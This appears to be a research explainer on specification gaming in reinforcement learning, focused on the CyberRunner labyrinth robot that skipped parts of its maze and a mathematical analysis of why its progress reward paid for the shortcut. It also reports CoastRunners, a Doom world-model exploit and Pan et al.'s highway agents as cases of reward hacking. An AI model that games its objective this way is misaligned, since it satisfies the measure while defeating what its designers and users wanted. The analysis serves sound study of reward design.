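# Specification gaming in physical-maze reinforcement learning: illegal shortcuts and how to prevent them

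## The labyrinth robot that skipped parts of its maze

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving what the designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave this definition in *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, and had by then collected around 60 examples. The problem is familiar in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The system becomes very good at what the reward measures, which is close to what the designer wants but not the same.

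CyberRunner is a robot that Thomas Bi and Raffaello D'Andrea built at ETH Zurich to play the tilting marble labyrinth, a wooden toy in which the player steers a ball past dozens of holes. In December 2023 they announced that the robot had beaten the fastest recorded human time after about six hours of practice. They also said that it had found ways to skip parts of the maze during training, and that they had needed to intervene to stop it. The case suits close study because there is little dispute about the task. The maze has one marked route, and anyone who has played the game knows that the ball has to follow it.

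### The game and the machine

The Swedish toy maker BRIO popularised the labyrinth in 1946 and has sold millions. The player turns two knobs on the sides of a wooden box to tilt a plate about two axes. The knobs pull on the plate through strings and springs, and the steel ball rolls downhill. A thick line winds between straight walls on the plate from the start to the finish. TechRadar's *My jaw hit the floor when I watched an AI master one* reports 60 holes along the way. If the ball drops into one, the player has to start again.

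The walls block many moves off the route, but the robot found shortcuts, so there are evidently places where the ball can leave the line and rejoin it further on. In those places, following the line is a rule of the game that the walls don't physically enforce.

In *Adaptive Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for a Real-World Labyrinth Game*, a later paper from the same laboratory, Gaber, Bi and D'Andrea (2024) use a simple, standard approximation for a solid ball on a slightly tilted plate. Along each axis, the ball accelerates at (5/7)gα, where g is gravitational acceleration and α is the tilt in radians. The factor of 5/7 appears because some of the energy goes into spinning the ball. One degree of tilt gives an acceleration of about 0.12 metres per second squared, enough to move a ball about 6 centimetres from rest in the first second.

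A real board differs from this in ways that are hard to model. The plate is uneven, so the true slope under the ball varies from place to place. Pores in the wood hold the ball back until it suddenly moves, the strings slip and respond late, and a bounce off a wall abruptly changes the ball's motion. Gaber and colleagues tried three hand-designed controllers on the board, with 25 runs each. A conventional feedback controller never finished. A controller that planned ahead with a simple linear model finished 12% of its runs, and the best of the three, which planned its way around the walls and holes, finished 28%, in 58 seconds on average. The researchers gave all three the route as a list of points to steer toward, so the order of the maze was largely built in. A learning robot has no such list, and stays on the route only as far as training reinforces doing so.

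Other groups had built labyrinth machines before. Gaber and colleagues report that Andersen and colleagues claimed a 75% success rate on the original board in the early 1990s, and that Frid and Nilsson reached 78% in 2020 after fitting a flatter plate and replacing the strings with a stiff linkage. Metzen, Kirchner and colleagues proposed the toy as a testbed for reinforcement learning in *The BRIO Labyrinth Game*. In *Combining Vision, Machine Learning and Automatic Control to Play the Labyrinth Game*, Öfjäll and Felsberg (2016) used a simple controller to supply the first training data for a learning controller, which then became much better than the simple one.

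CyberRunner uses two motors to turn the knobs and a camera above the board that takes 55 pictures a second. Software extracts the robot's inputs from each picture. In a recorded talk, AI Tinkerers' *CyberRunner*, a member of the project lists these inputs as the position of the ball, the angles of the plate, the direction of the path, and an image of 64 by 64 pixels. According to the team's preprint, the image is a crop centred on the current position in the maze, so it shows the walls and holes nearby. Because the inputs included the direction of the path, CyberRunner had information about where the marked route led, and a lack of that information can't explain the shortcuts.

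The ETH team trained the robot entirely on the real board, without a simulator or recordings of human play. Many robotics groups train in a simulator first, where practice is easier and nothing breaks. The speaker in the AI Tinkerers talk confirmed that a person had put the ball back by hand after every run in the original work. The team has since designed a mechanism that returns the marbles along a track, and the CyberRunner documentation includes instructions for building it.

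### Reward, return and specification gaming

CyberRunner learns a policy, a function that turns what the robot has observed into its next action. Each action is a command to the two motors, and the policy issues a new one at every time step of 1/55 of a second, or about 18 milliseconds. A 15-second run therefore contains about 825 decisions, few of which matter much on their own.

After each step the software computes a reward, a single number. CyberRunner's reward is the progress that the ball has made along the marked route since the step before. The policy that earns the most at the next step may do badly later (a ball at full speed makes fine progress until it meets a hole), so training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

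G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that sets how fast future rewards lose weight. At 55 steps per second, even a small discount per step strongly favors earlier rewards. For example, if γ were 0.997, a value chosen only for illustration, a reward one second away would be weighted at about 85% and a reward fifteen seconds away at about 8%.

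The sum of rewards stops at a terminal state, which is a state that ends the run. When the ball falls into a hole, it reaches a terminal state, and the policy loses any reward it could have received on the rest of the route. A robot can therefore learn to avoid holes without an explicit penalty for falling into them.

The policy receives information only through these channels. If the designers want the ball to pass every stretch of the line in order, some part of the set-up has to lower the return when it doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward, so the conditions that end a run are part of the specification too. They attribute specification gaming to mistakes in the specification rather than to flaws in the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse, since it may find an intricate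 way to exploit a mistake that a weaker one would have missed. When the objective is a reward, specification gaming is also called reward hacking.

Whether a surprising solution is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to test a learning algorithm may be pleased to see it exploit a loophole. They also admit that they have no objective way to distinguish gaming from welcome inventiveness, such as AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised Go experts in its match against Lee Sedol.

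Illegal shortcuts are easier to identify in the labyrinth than in most tasks because it has a rule about the route. An illegal shortcut reaches the goal by breaking a rule of the task, such as by skipping part of the marked route. CyberRunner's policy also uses the walls to redirect the ball at speed, according to the AI Tinkerers talk, but the rules allow this. Gaber and colleagues suggest that future hand-designed controllers should exploit collisions in the same way.

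A robot can also misbehave when its reward is correct. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. Their agent earned its reward in training by following an expert that visited coloured spheres in the correct order, and it kept following when they replaced the expert with one that visited them in the wrong order. CyberRunner's shortcuts appeared during training, before the team had acted against them, which points to a gap in the specification instead.

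### Two sets of results

Two sets of figures for CyberRunner are in circulation, the first from the team's 2023 preprint. After 5.05 hours of training (1 million time steps), the robot finished 38 of 50 test runs (76%), and its successful runs took 15.73 seconds on average. The preprint compares this with a human best of 15.95 seconds.

The second set of figures accompanied the public announcement, which Pasini (2023) reproduced on 20 December in *ETH Zurich researchers created an AI robot that beats humans at labyrith*. According to the announcement, training took 1.2 million steps, or 6.06 hours, and the robot beat the fastest human by over 6%. The Next Web (2023) gave the times as 14.48 seconds for the robot and 15.41 seconds for Lars Göran Danielsson, who has played the game since 1988 and set his record in 2022.

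| | Preprint | Announcement and press |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1 million | 1.2 million |
| Training time | 5.05 hours | 6.06 hours |
| Robot's time | 15.73 s (average of successful runs) | 14.48 s |
| Human best | 15.95 s | 15.41 s |
| Robot's lead | 1.4% | 6.0% |

The two robot times probably measure different things. BGR's *CyberRunner AI beats humans in physical skill game for the first time* (2023) describes 14.48 seconds as the robot's "fastest time", and a fastest run will look better than an average over 38 runs. The robot had also practised for 20% longer when it set that time. The figures don't show how much of the 1.25-second gap comes from the extra practice and how much from picking the best run.

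The human times also differ, and the choice between them determines whether CyberRunner's average of 15.73 seconds beats the human best. It is faster than the preprint's human time of 15.95 seconds but slower than Danielsson's 15.41. Danielsson set his time in 2022, so the preprint's human figure was already out of date when it appeared, unless the two times belong to different versions of the challenge. The preprint and Gaber and colleagues' paper, both from the laboratory, link to separate entries on RecordSetter, a website that collects such records, which is consistent with more than one record being on file. Comparing the robot's 14.48 seconds with the human 15.95 gives a lead of 9%, which the team never claimed.

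Even within the preprint, the comparison is a little odd, since it is between the robot's average successful run and a person's best run. That makes the robot's speed more impressive, but the average leaves out the 12 runs in 50 that failed.

Both training times equal the number of steps divided by 55 steps per second, so they seem to include only time in play and not the hours somebody spent fetching the ball.

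No easily found account of the laboratory's later work resolves the discrepancy. Gaber and colleagues write that the learning robot beat the best human player, but they give no time. *Mastering the Labyrinth Game* (Bi, Marot and colleagues, 2025), presented at the robotics conference IROS, describes another learning method for the game. Until a source explains how the two sets of times relate, it is safest to quote each robot time only with the human time from the same source.

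### The public record of the shortcuts

The team has described the cheating in only a few sentences. According to the announcement, as reproduced by Pasini, CyberRunner "naturally" discovered shortcuts while learning. It found ways to "cheat" (the quotation marks are in the original) by skipping certain parts of the maze. Bi and D'Andrea then "had to step in and explicitly instruct it" not to take any of the shortcuts.

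CyberRunner takes no instructions in language, so to "instruct" it, the researchers must have changed something in the training set-up. A press interview with D'Andrea at the time supports this. According to the interview, nobody had told the robot at first that it must not cheat, and the researchers later added rules that penalised cheating. The preprint lists skipping parts of the maze among the things the policy has to avoid, and doing so ends the run.

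Together, these accounts suggest a plausible order of events in which the robot trained without an effective rule against skipping and found the shortcuts, then the team added the rule, and the published results followed. Reporters also took the record to stand without the cheating. But this order is reconstructed from three short statements, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the team restarted training from scratch or had the existing policy unlearn the shortcuts. This matters to anyone copying the fix, because a policy that has already practised a shortcut may be harder to correct than one that never tried it.

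Other press reports add very little evidence. Popular Science's *Watch an AI-leveraging robot beat humans in this classic maze puzzle game* explains that the shortcuts left the marked path and shortened the robot's runs, and TechRadar likewise says the robot sometimes ignored the path. Both are reasonable readings of the announcement, but neither appears to be an independent observation. Some claims changed as outlets repeated them. The Next Web remarked that research is studying cheating as an innate human trait, while Fox News, in nearly the same words, said that CyberRunner's own makers are studying it. Such articles should together count as one source, the announcement.

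The word "cheat" also suggests intention, and nobody has published evidence of any. The documented facts are that the ball skipped parts of the route during training and that two researchers considered this a violation. A policy can learn to do this simply because runs with skips score higher.

The published accounts don't specify which parts of the maze CyberRunner skipped, in how many runs it did so, or how much time it saved. They also don't compare the same policy's times with and without the rule. The robot may have cut a single corner near the end or bypassed half the board. The team did publish the reward, so one can work out how much a skipped stretch would have been worth to the policy.

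## How a reward for progress pays for a shortcut

Rewarding CyberRunner for progress along the marked route looks hard to fault, since the researchers wanted the ball to reach the end quickly. Bi and D'Andrea (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Learning to Solve a Real-World Labyrinth Game*, the preprint with the first set of results, define the reward at time step k as

r(k) = l(k+1) − l(k)

Here l is the path coordinate, which measures how far along the marked route the ball is. The reward r is a progress reward, equal to the change in l from one time step to the next. To compute l, the researchers placed waypoints along the line drawn on the board and joined them with straight segments. At every step, the software finds the point on these segments closest to the ball and sets l to that point's distance along the route.

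The path coordinate therefore depends on where the ball is now, not on how it got there. "Nearest" means nearest in a straight line across the plate, even through a wall. Both details matter a lot in the labyrinth because its route keeps folding back on itself, though neither would matter in a single straight corridor.

### The jump between neighbouring corridors

Suppose the route runs along one corridor, makes a U-turn, and comes back along a parallel corridor. Let w be the distance between the two legs of the line, and let the ball be at a distance d before the turn. Now the ball drifts sideways out of the first corridor toward the second. Until it is halfway across, the nearest point on the route is on the first leg, at distance d before the turn. Once it crosses the midline, the nearest point is on the second leg, at distance d after the turn. Between those two points the route covers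 d to reach the turn, w to get across, and d to come back, so the path coordinate jumps by

2d + w

If the legs are 3 cm apart and the ball crosses 10 cm before the turn, the jump is 23 cm. The ball itself may have moved only a few millimetres in that time step. At 30 cm per second it covers about 5.5 mm per step, so a step of ordinary rolling earns about half a centimetre of progress, and this crossing earns as much as 42 of them. (The dimensions and the speed are invented for the example.)

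The jump in progress grows by 2 cm for every extra centimetre between the ball and the turn. Crossing right beside the turn gains very little, while crossing at the far end of two long parallel corridors gains almost the length of both. The crossings that earn the most reward are also the ones that would save a cheating human the most time.

On most of the board a wall prevents the crossing, but the reward formula doesn't account for walls. If the drawn line runs well off-centre in its corridor, the midline between two legs could lie inside the corridor rather than under the wall. A ball rolling along that wall would then earn the jump without leaving its corridor. It would lose the same amount on rolling back, since crossing in the other direction subtracts 23 cm. Nobody has reported this happening on the real board.

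This analysis assumes the software follows the published definition literally, which sets no limit on how far the nearest point may move between steps. Software that searched only a short stretch around the previous point would behave differently, but the preprint doesn't mention such a restriction.

The robot's inputs change along with the path coordinate. CyberRunner receives the direction of the route as five points spaced along the path ahead, starting at the point nearest the ball, so after the crossing these points lie along the second corridor. The policy has a memory of past inputs and could in principle retain some trace of the skip, but later rewards are the same as if the ball had rolled around the turn.

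The ETH team had good precedent for its reward, which is a common design. ROAR's *Reward Function*, a documentation page for driving-simulator software, describes the same method of projecting the vehicle onto the closest point of a waypoint path and rewarding the distance gained since the last step. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train a racing agent that beat the fastest laps of more than 50,000 human players.

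### Why leaving the line costs nothing

Bi and D'Andrea considered penalizing the robot when the ball left the drawn path but decided against it, because the best trajectory doesn't necessarily follow that path. A fast ball cuts the inside of bends and rebounds off walls. The trained policy also steered the ball very close to some of the holes to save time, which the researchers blame for failed runs.

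Racing research gives some idea of how much such a penalty can hurt performance. In *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021) trained simulated one-tenth-scale cars with several rewards, including one for progress along a reference line and one for speed along the line minus a penalty for distance from it. They tried both rewards with the centre line of the track and with a precomputed line of minimum curvature, which is usually close to the fastest way around.

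| Reward | Reference line | Lap without obstacles | Lap with obstacles | Laps completed with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Centre | 8.5 s | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
| Speed minus deviation | Centre | 9.5 s | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Progress | Minimum curvature | 9.6 s | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Speed minus deviation | Minimum curvature | 8.5 s | 8.8 s | 94.3% |

On an empty track, the network trained with the penalty was a second slower when the reference was the centre line and about a second faster when it was the minimum-curvature line. With obstacles, it was faster with either line. The experiment doesn't isolate the penalty, because the two rewards also measure forward movement differently, and each network only corrected the steering of a controller that was already following the minimum-curvature line. But the results on the empty track fit the common-sense view that keeping a vehicle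 near a line helps if the line is fast and hurts if it isn't. The line on a BRIO board shows the order of the maze, and nobody designed it as a racing line, so Bi and D'Andrea's concern seems reasonable. They don't report trying a penalty, so we don't know how much, if at all, it would slow the ball in the labyrinth.

A stronger reason to doubt the penalty is that it would barely reduce the reward for the shortcut. A ball crossing between legs 3 cm apart is never more than 1.5 cm from the route, and its distance from the line averages 0.75 cm during the crossing. At 30 cm per second, it crosses in under six steps. A penalty proportional to distance could cancel the 23 cm jump only if it were so steep that a ball rolling 1 mm off the line lost everything it earned. Any weaker penalty would leave part of the jump in place, and would also penalize every fast legal path that stays off the centre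 for longer than the shortcut does.

Legal driving also produces small jumps in the path coordinate. Suppose the ball cuts the corner of a right-angled bend, passing 1 cm inside both legs of the line. When it crosses the diagonal of the bend, the nearest point on the line switches from 1 cm before the corner to 1 cm after it, and the path coordinate rises by 2 cm at once. The same formula rewards this jump and the 23 cm jump from crossing between corridors. The reward depends on the size of the jump, not on whether the rules allow the move.

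Designers of racing agents have had to add the rules separately from the progress reward. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) combines a progress reward with a penalty for cutting corners, based on how long the car has at least three tyres outside the track. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025) uses the same combination. Both papers also penalize the agent for using walls to change direction quickly, which CyberRunner does legally. A progress reward is compatible with either allowing or forbidding this use of walls, so it can't determine which rule applies.

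### What a skip is worth over a whole run

It is tempting to conclude that the ball gets 23 cm of reward for nothing. But a ball that goes the long way around gets the 23 cm too. If the rewards of a whole run are added up without discounting, every intermediate value of l appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel:

[l(1) − l(0)] + [l(2) − l(1)] + … + [l(N) − l(N−1)] = l(N) − l(0)

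The total progress reward depends only on where the run starts and ends. Any run that reaches the finish therefore earns a reward equal to the full length of the route, whether or not the ball skips part of it. A skip brings part of this reward earlier and lets the ball avoid the holes along the skipped stretch.

How much more a reward is worth when it arrives earlier depends on the discount factor γ. Bi and D'Andrea trained the policy with the DreamerV3 algorithm and its default settings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DreamerV3, gives γ = 0.997, so the value used for illustration earlier is very probably the one they used. This is a short horizon for this game, because a steady reward that continued forever would be worth only 1/(1 − 0.997), or about 333, times its value at a single step, and 333 steps last about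 six seconds.

Now consider a run at constant speed with no falls. The preprint's average successful run of 15.73 seconds contains 865 steps. If the whole route has length 1, each step earns 1/865. With a steady reward of c per step, the return over the next n steps is

c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

At step 200, the ball has covered 23% of the route and has 665 steps to go. The formula gives a return of 0.33 for the rest of the legal run. If the ball instead skips the next 30% of the route in a single step, it receives a reward of 0.30 at once and has about 405 steps left, which raises the return to 0.57.

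| Return ahead at step 200 | From the 30% stretch | From the rest of the route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal route | 0.209 | 0.124 | 0.333 |
| With the skip | 0.300 | 0.271 | 0.571 |

The lump of 0.30 looks like the main prize, but it accounts for less than half of the gain. On the legal route the ball would have collected 0.209 for the same stretch, so being paid all at once adds only 0.091. The larger part, 0.147, comes from everything after the skip, which now arrives 4.7 seconds sooner. (Ending the run at the skip, as the published version of CyberRunner does, strikes out this later income.)

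This calculation is only an illustration. A real ball doesn't roll at constant speed, lining up a skip takes time, and the size of CyberRunner's actual skips is unknown. The comparison is fairly robust to these assumptions, though. The skip would still beat the legal route if two attempts in five dropped the ball straight into a hole, since 0.6 × 0.571 is about 0.34, or if it took up to three seconds of preparation that earned no reward. Skipping only 5% of the route would still raise the return from 0.33 to 0.37, a gain of about an eighth.

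The choice of γ matters more. With γ = 0.99, the 30% skip would multiply the return ahead by 3.6, and with γ = 0.999 by only 1.2. With γ = 1 it would make no difference, but there would also be no incentive for speed on the legal route, because a one-minute run would earn as much as a 15-second run. In this design, the discount rewards both speed and the skip because both get the robot to later rewards sooner.

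The risk of falling on the legal route adds to the shortcut's advantage. The final policy finished 76% of its test runs. If the danger were spread evenly along the route, which it surely isn't, about 8% of the balls entering the skipped stretch would fall into a hole there. Without discounting, the expected return from step 200 onward would then be 0.69 on the legal route and 0.74 with a safe skip. With γ = 0.997, these would be 0.31 and 0.56. For a policy this good, most of the gain therefore comes from receiving the reward earlier.

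The incentive to skip a hard section was probably strongest early in training, when the robot was still bad at the game. A policy that gets through a difficult stretch one time in ten misses nine-tenths of the reward it could have earned beyond it. Skipping the stretch makes all of that reward available, so a poor player gains more from the skip than a good one does.

### Whether the dense reward is to blame

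A progress reward is dense, meaning that the robot receives feedback at nearly every step. A sparse reward is given rarely, for example only at the finish. One could argue that the team caused the problem by rewarding progress, which is only a stand-in for what it wanted, and that rewarding the actual goal of finishing fast would have removed the loophole.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that a single reward of 1 at the finish replaces the progress reward and γ stays at 0.997, so that an earlier finish is worth more. At step 200, the return is about 0.14 on the legal route and about 0.30 with the 30% skip, more than double. The shortcut's proportional advantage is therefore even larger than under the progress reward. A penalty of one point per step until the finish also favours the shortcut, since the total penalty is 665 points on the legal route and about 406 with the skip. Rewarding only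 a fast finish therefore favours the shortcut, whether the reward comes along the way or at the end.

The specification therefore lacked a rule against skipping, and switching from a dense to a sparse reward would not have added one. Reward density does affect how easily a robot learns the shortcut. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that a reward matching the true measure of success is often sparse and hard to learn from, and that experts usually replace it with a dense one through ad hoc trial and error. Fuchs and colleagues rewarded progress instead of lap time for this reason. A change in lap time is hard to trace to the action that caused it, while progress can be measured over any interval.

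The jump in l is easy to trace to its cause, because the robot receives the reward of dozens or hundreds of ordinary steps within the same 18 milliseconds in which the ball crosses the midline. It can learn the shortcut without ever having finished the maze. Under a sparse reward, a robot that skipped part of the route and then fell into the next hole would get no reward for the skip. To learn the shortcut, it would have to reach the finish and then work out which of several hundred decisions had saved the time.

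The agent might still have learned the shortcut with a sparse reward. Early in training, it is most likely to reach the finish by a route with fewer holes, and skipping part of the maze avoids some of them. Its first successful run might therefore be an illegal one, in which case the sparse reward would reinforce the skip along with everything else in that run. The team published no training run with a sparse reward, so we don't know whether this would happen on the real board.

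The defence of the dense reward is also limited, because a progress reward can be designed to discourage skipping. If the robot had received nothing for the skipped stretch, its return after the skip would have been 0.27, less than the 0.33 of the legal route. Rewarding the jump encouraged skipping instead. The design therefore had two faults. It lacked a rule about the route, which any reward for speed would also have needed, and its path coordinate jumped, so the violation was rewarded quickly and was easy to learn.

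### What potential-based shaping can and cannot fix

Reinforcement learning has a well-known theorem about when extra rewards are safe. Designers often start with a sparse reward for the real task and add smaller rewards as guidance along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The danger is that the guidance may change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for a move from s to s′ adds the reward

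F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Rewards of this form do not change the optimal policy or the ranking of all other policies by return. The theorem also shows that no essentially different form can guarantee this when the designer knows nothing about the task's rewards or dynamics.

The proof is the cancelling sum from before, now with discounting. The reward F at step k has weight γᵏ, so the term γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the term −Φ(s) from the next. Over a run of N steps that starts in s₀ and ends in s_N, what remains is

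γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The second term is the same for every policy, because they all start in the same place. The first depends on where and when the run ends, so it could favour one policy over another. Müller and Kudenko therefore stress that the potential has to be zero in every terminal state. They apply the same requirement to runs that the designer cuts off after a fixed number of steps, a case that is easy to overlook.

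CyberRunner's reward is close to this form. With the path coordinate as the potential, it splits into

l(k+1) − l(k) = [γl(k+1) − l(k)] + (1 − γ)l(k+1)

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping. The remainder is a reward at every step equal to 0.3% of the current path coordinate. The last step is different because the potential must drop to zero when the run ends. Its remainder is the whole final path coordinate, which equals the total discounted reward the ball would get by staying at that point forever and receiving 0.3% per step.

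So the progress reward ranks policies in the same way as a small per-step reward that is larger the further along the route the ball is. This equivalent reward contains no lump sum at the crossing. In the worked example, the skip raises the reward from about 0.0007 to about 0.0016 per step, and the ball stays further along than it would have been without the skip until it finishes. Taking the skip still earns 0.24 more in total, as before. Spreading the reward out would make the shortcut harder to notice during training, but no less attractive to a policy that had found it.

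If the team had followed the theorem exactly, with a reward of 1 at the finish and F as guidance, the shortcut would still have been the better choice. It is already better under the finish reward alone, and the theorem guarantees that adding F doesn't change that. The shortcut would also have been easy to learn, because the potential jumps at the midline and so F would have jumped there too. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal behavior under the original reward, even when the designer doesn't want that behavior.

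The theorem does protect against a different kind of failure, in which an agent collects the same reward repeatedly. The standard example is CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI used this score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the trained boat turned in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, timing its movement to hit three targets just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

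Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as shaping rewards that were not potential-based, and the scoring supports this reading. Each lap of the lagoon returns the boat to roughly where it began, with points for three more targets that the game never takes away. Potential-based rewards cannot accumulate like this, because any potential the boat gains on the way out is lost on the way back, so the gains and losses cancel over a closed loop.

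CyberRunner's progress reward has nearly the same protection. A ball that crosses to the second corridor and returns a second later gains 23 cm and then loses 23 cm, but discounting weights the loss at 85%. The net gain is 3.5 cm, because the progress reward lacks the factor γ in front of l(k+1). A ball that stays ahead keeps all 23 cm, so going back and forth is never the best strategy.

The two cases need different fixes. A reward for progress around the course would have removed the CoastRunners boat's incentive to stay in the lagoon. But without a rule requiring it to follow the course, the boat could still have earned the full reward after cutting across a bend, just as CyberRunner could after skipping a corridor.

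## How a learning robot finds a shortcut

CyberRunner's reward made skipping worthwhile, but the robot still had to come across a skip and learn to repeat it. Bi and D'Andrea published no log of the runs in which it cheated, so any account of how it did this is an inference from DreamerV3, the learning algorithm they used, and from how they connected it to the board.

### From one accidental crossing to a habit

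DreamerV3 trains three neural networks. The world model predicts what follows an action, the actor, or policy, chooses actions, and the critic estimates future return. The actor steers the real ball but learns only from imagined runs that the world model generates.

While the ball rolls, the actor outputs probabilities and the software draws each action from them, without planning ahead. Some of this randomness is deliberate, because training includes a small bonus for varied actions to keep the actor exploring. The board's pores and slipping strings add more. Sooner or later, the ball rolls out of one corridor and into the next at a place where the walls allow it. If early runs lasted five seconds on average, five hours of play would contain about 3,600 of them, and an accident that happened once in 500 runs would happen about seven times. (Both rates are invented for the example.)

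The crossing has no effect on the policy until the run ends, when the software adds the run to the replay buffer, a store of past experience, and copies the latest version of the actor to the board. The learner can then draw the same crossing from the buffer many times, so even a rare accident can affect the policy.

The world model trains on these stored sequences to predict the next inputs, the reward, and whether the run continues. A crossing should be easy to recognise in the data because the path points in the robot's inputs jump at the same step as the reward. The robot's image covers a 6 cm square around the ball, so it can also show the gap. The reward predictor can represent the unusually large reward because it spreads its probabilities over reward sizes that grow exponentially.

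DreamerV3 then takes stored situations, such as a ball approaching the gap, and lets the actor and the world model continue from there for 16 steps, or 0.29 seconds. The actions are again random, so some of these continuations cross and others don't. At each step t of an imagined run, Hafner and colleagues compute the return as

R(t) = r(t) + γc(t)[(1 − λ)v(t) + λR(t+1)]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate of the return that follows, and λ sets how much weight goes to the rest of the imagined run instead of that estimate. The term c, from the continue predictor, is 1 if the run goes on and 0 if it ends. When c is 0, everything after r(t) drops out. Before the team started ending runs for skipping, c would have stayed at 1 after a safe crossing, so the later rewards still counted.

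Training makes an action more likely when R exceeds the critic's estimate and less likely when R is below it. Early in training, R would far exceed the estimate at a crossing. Suppose the policy usually loses the ball within a second. If the whole route is worth 1, a second of play earns a discounted reward of only about 0.06, even at the final policy's speed. A crossing that skips 30% of the route immediately earns 0.30, five times as much, not counting later rewards.

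An imagined run of 0.29 seconds is too short to include much of the approach to the gap, so the critic has to learn the value of earlier situations from its estimates for later ones. Once it assigns a high value to the situations just before a crossing, imagined runs that end in those situations also get a high return, which raises its estimates for earlier ones. If a skip needs two seconds of preparation, the value has to pass back through about seven imagined runs. The critic also trains on real sequences from the buffer, which may speed this up.

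The updated actor crosses slightly more often on the real board. These crossings enter the buffer, the predictions improve, and skips become more common. Failed attempts enter the buffer too, so the policy also learns which approaches end in a hole.

The first skip may also have happened in the world model's simulated runs, before any real ball had crossed. The model could have predicted a large reward for crossing based on what it had learned about positions and rewards. The actor would then have practised the move before trying it on the board. The team's published training curve wouldn't settle this even if it covered the cheating runs, because it plots the accumulated reward of each run. If that is a plain sum, legal and illegal finishes get the same score.

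### What mirroring could add

As the learner drew sequences from the buffer, the ETH team randomly mirrored their positions, images and motor commands about the plate's two axes, which gave four versions of the labyrinth. In a simulation of the game, with 16 training runs per setting, mirroring raised the final score for the same amount of practice.

Mirroring would have applied to accidental skips too, turning a crossing to the left into an additional example of a crossing to the right. This could help the policy use a similar gap elsewhere on the board. The speaker in the AI Tinkerers talk said the robot learns a maze pattern faster when the pattern recurs in a different orientation. That is consistent with mirroring having this effect, but the remark wasn't about skips, and the faster learning could have other causes.

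Mirroring doesn't make skips more common in the training data, because each sequence counts once whether or not the software flips it. The inputs also include the ball's position on the plate, so a similar gap in another place doesn't give the policy identical inputs. Mirroring is therefore more likely to have helped the policy transfer a known skip to a new place than to find the first one.

### Shortcuts that exist only in the world model

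A policy that trains on imagined runs can also exploit errors in the world model. The best-known example comes from *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the video game Doom where the player has to survive monsters' fireballs for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. They recorded 10,000 runs of random play, trained a world model on them, and then trained a small controller entirely inside that model.

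In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some imagined games. When a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear, a trick that doesn't work in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a learned model is only approximate and is often wrong in situations unlike its training data. A policy may look good in the model because it goes to those situations. Their controller also received the model's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game's internal memory. DreamerV3's actor receives its world model's hidden state too.

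They made the errors harder to exploit by adding randomness to the imagined game, controlled by a setting called temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it got a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge. It then did no better than random play in the real game. Raising the temperature, which adds randomness, improved real-game scores until the imagined game became too hard to learn from. Scores varied a lot between games (the standard deviation at a temperature of 1.15 was 556), so the best temperature is uncertain, but the failure at low temperatures is clear.

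CyberRunner's ball really did skip parts of the maze, so its shortcuts exploited the reward rather than errors in the world model. Such shortcuts keep working in reality, but an exploit of the world model fails when the policy tries it on the real board. If the policy had imagined the ball passing through a wall, the real ball would have hit the wall, and the buffer would then have contained evidence against the prediction. DreamerV3 keeps retraining its world model on such evidence, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber trained theirs only once. DreamerV3's imagined runs are also short and start from real situations, so errors have less time to build up. None of this prevents illegal shortcuts on the real board, because a more accurate world model would only better predict the reward for skipping parts of the maze.

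### Whether stronger learners exploit more

Finding and using a shortcut takes exploration and skill, so better learners might do it more often. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in simulations of highway traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They designed nine proxy rewards, each of which stood in for the true objective but weighted its parts differently, measured something else, or covered only part of the problem. They trained agents on each proxy, then scored them on the true objective.

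The researchers mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As further checks, they varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions, and the quality of its observations. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. For four of these five, the fall was abrupt, which they call a phase transition.

One abrupt fall occurred in a task where cars merged onto a highway. The true objective included a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slightly slowed the others. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which let the many cars already on the highway drive faster but left the people on the ramp stuck. Extending the trend from the smaller networks would not have predicted this.

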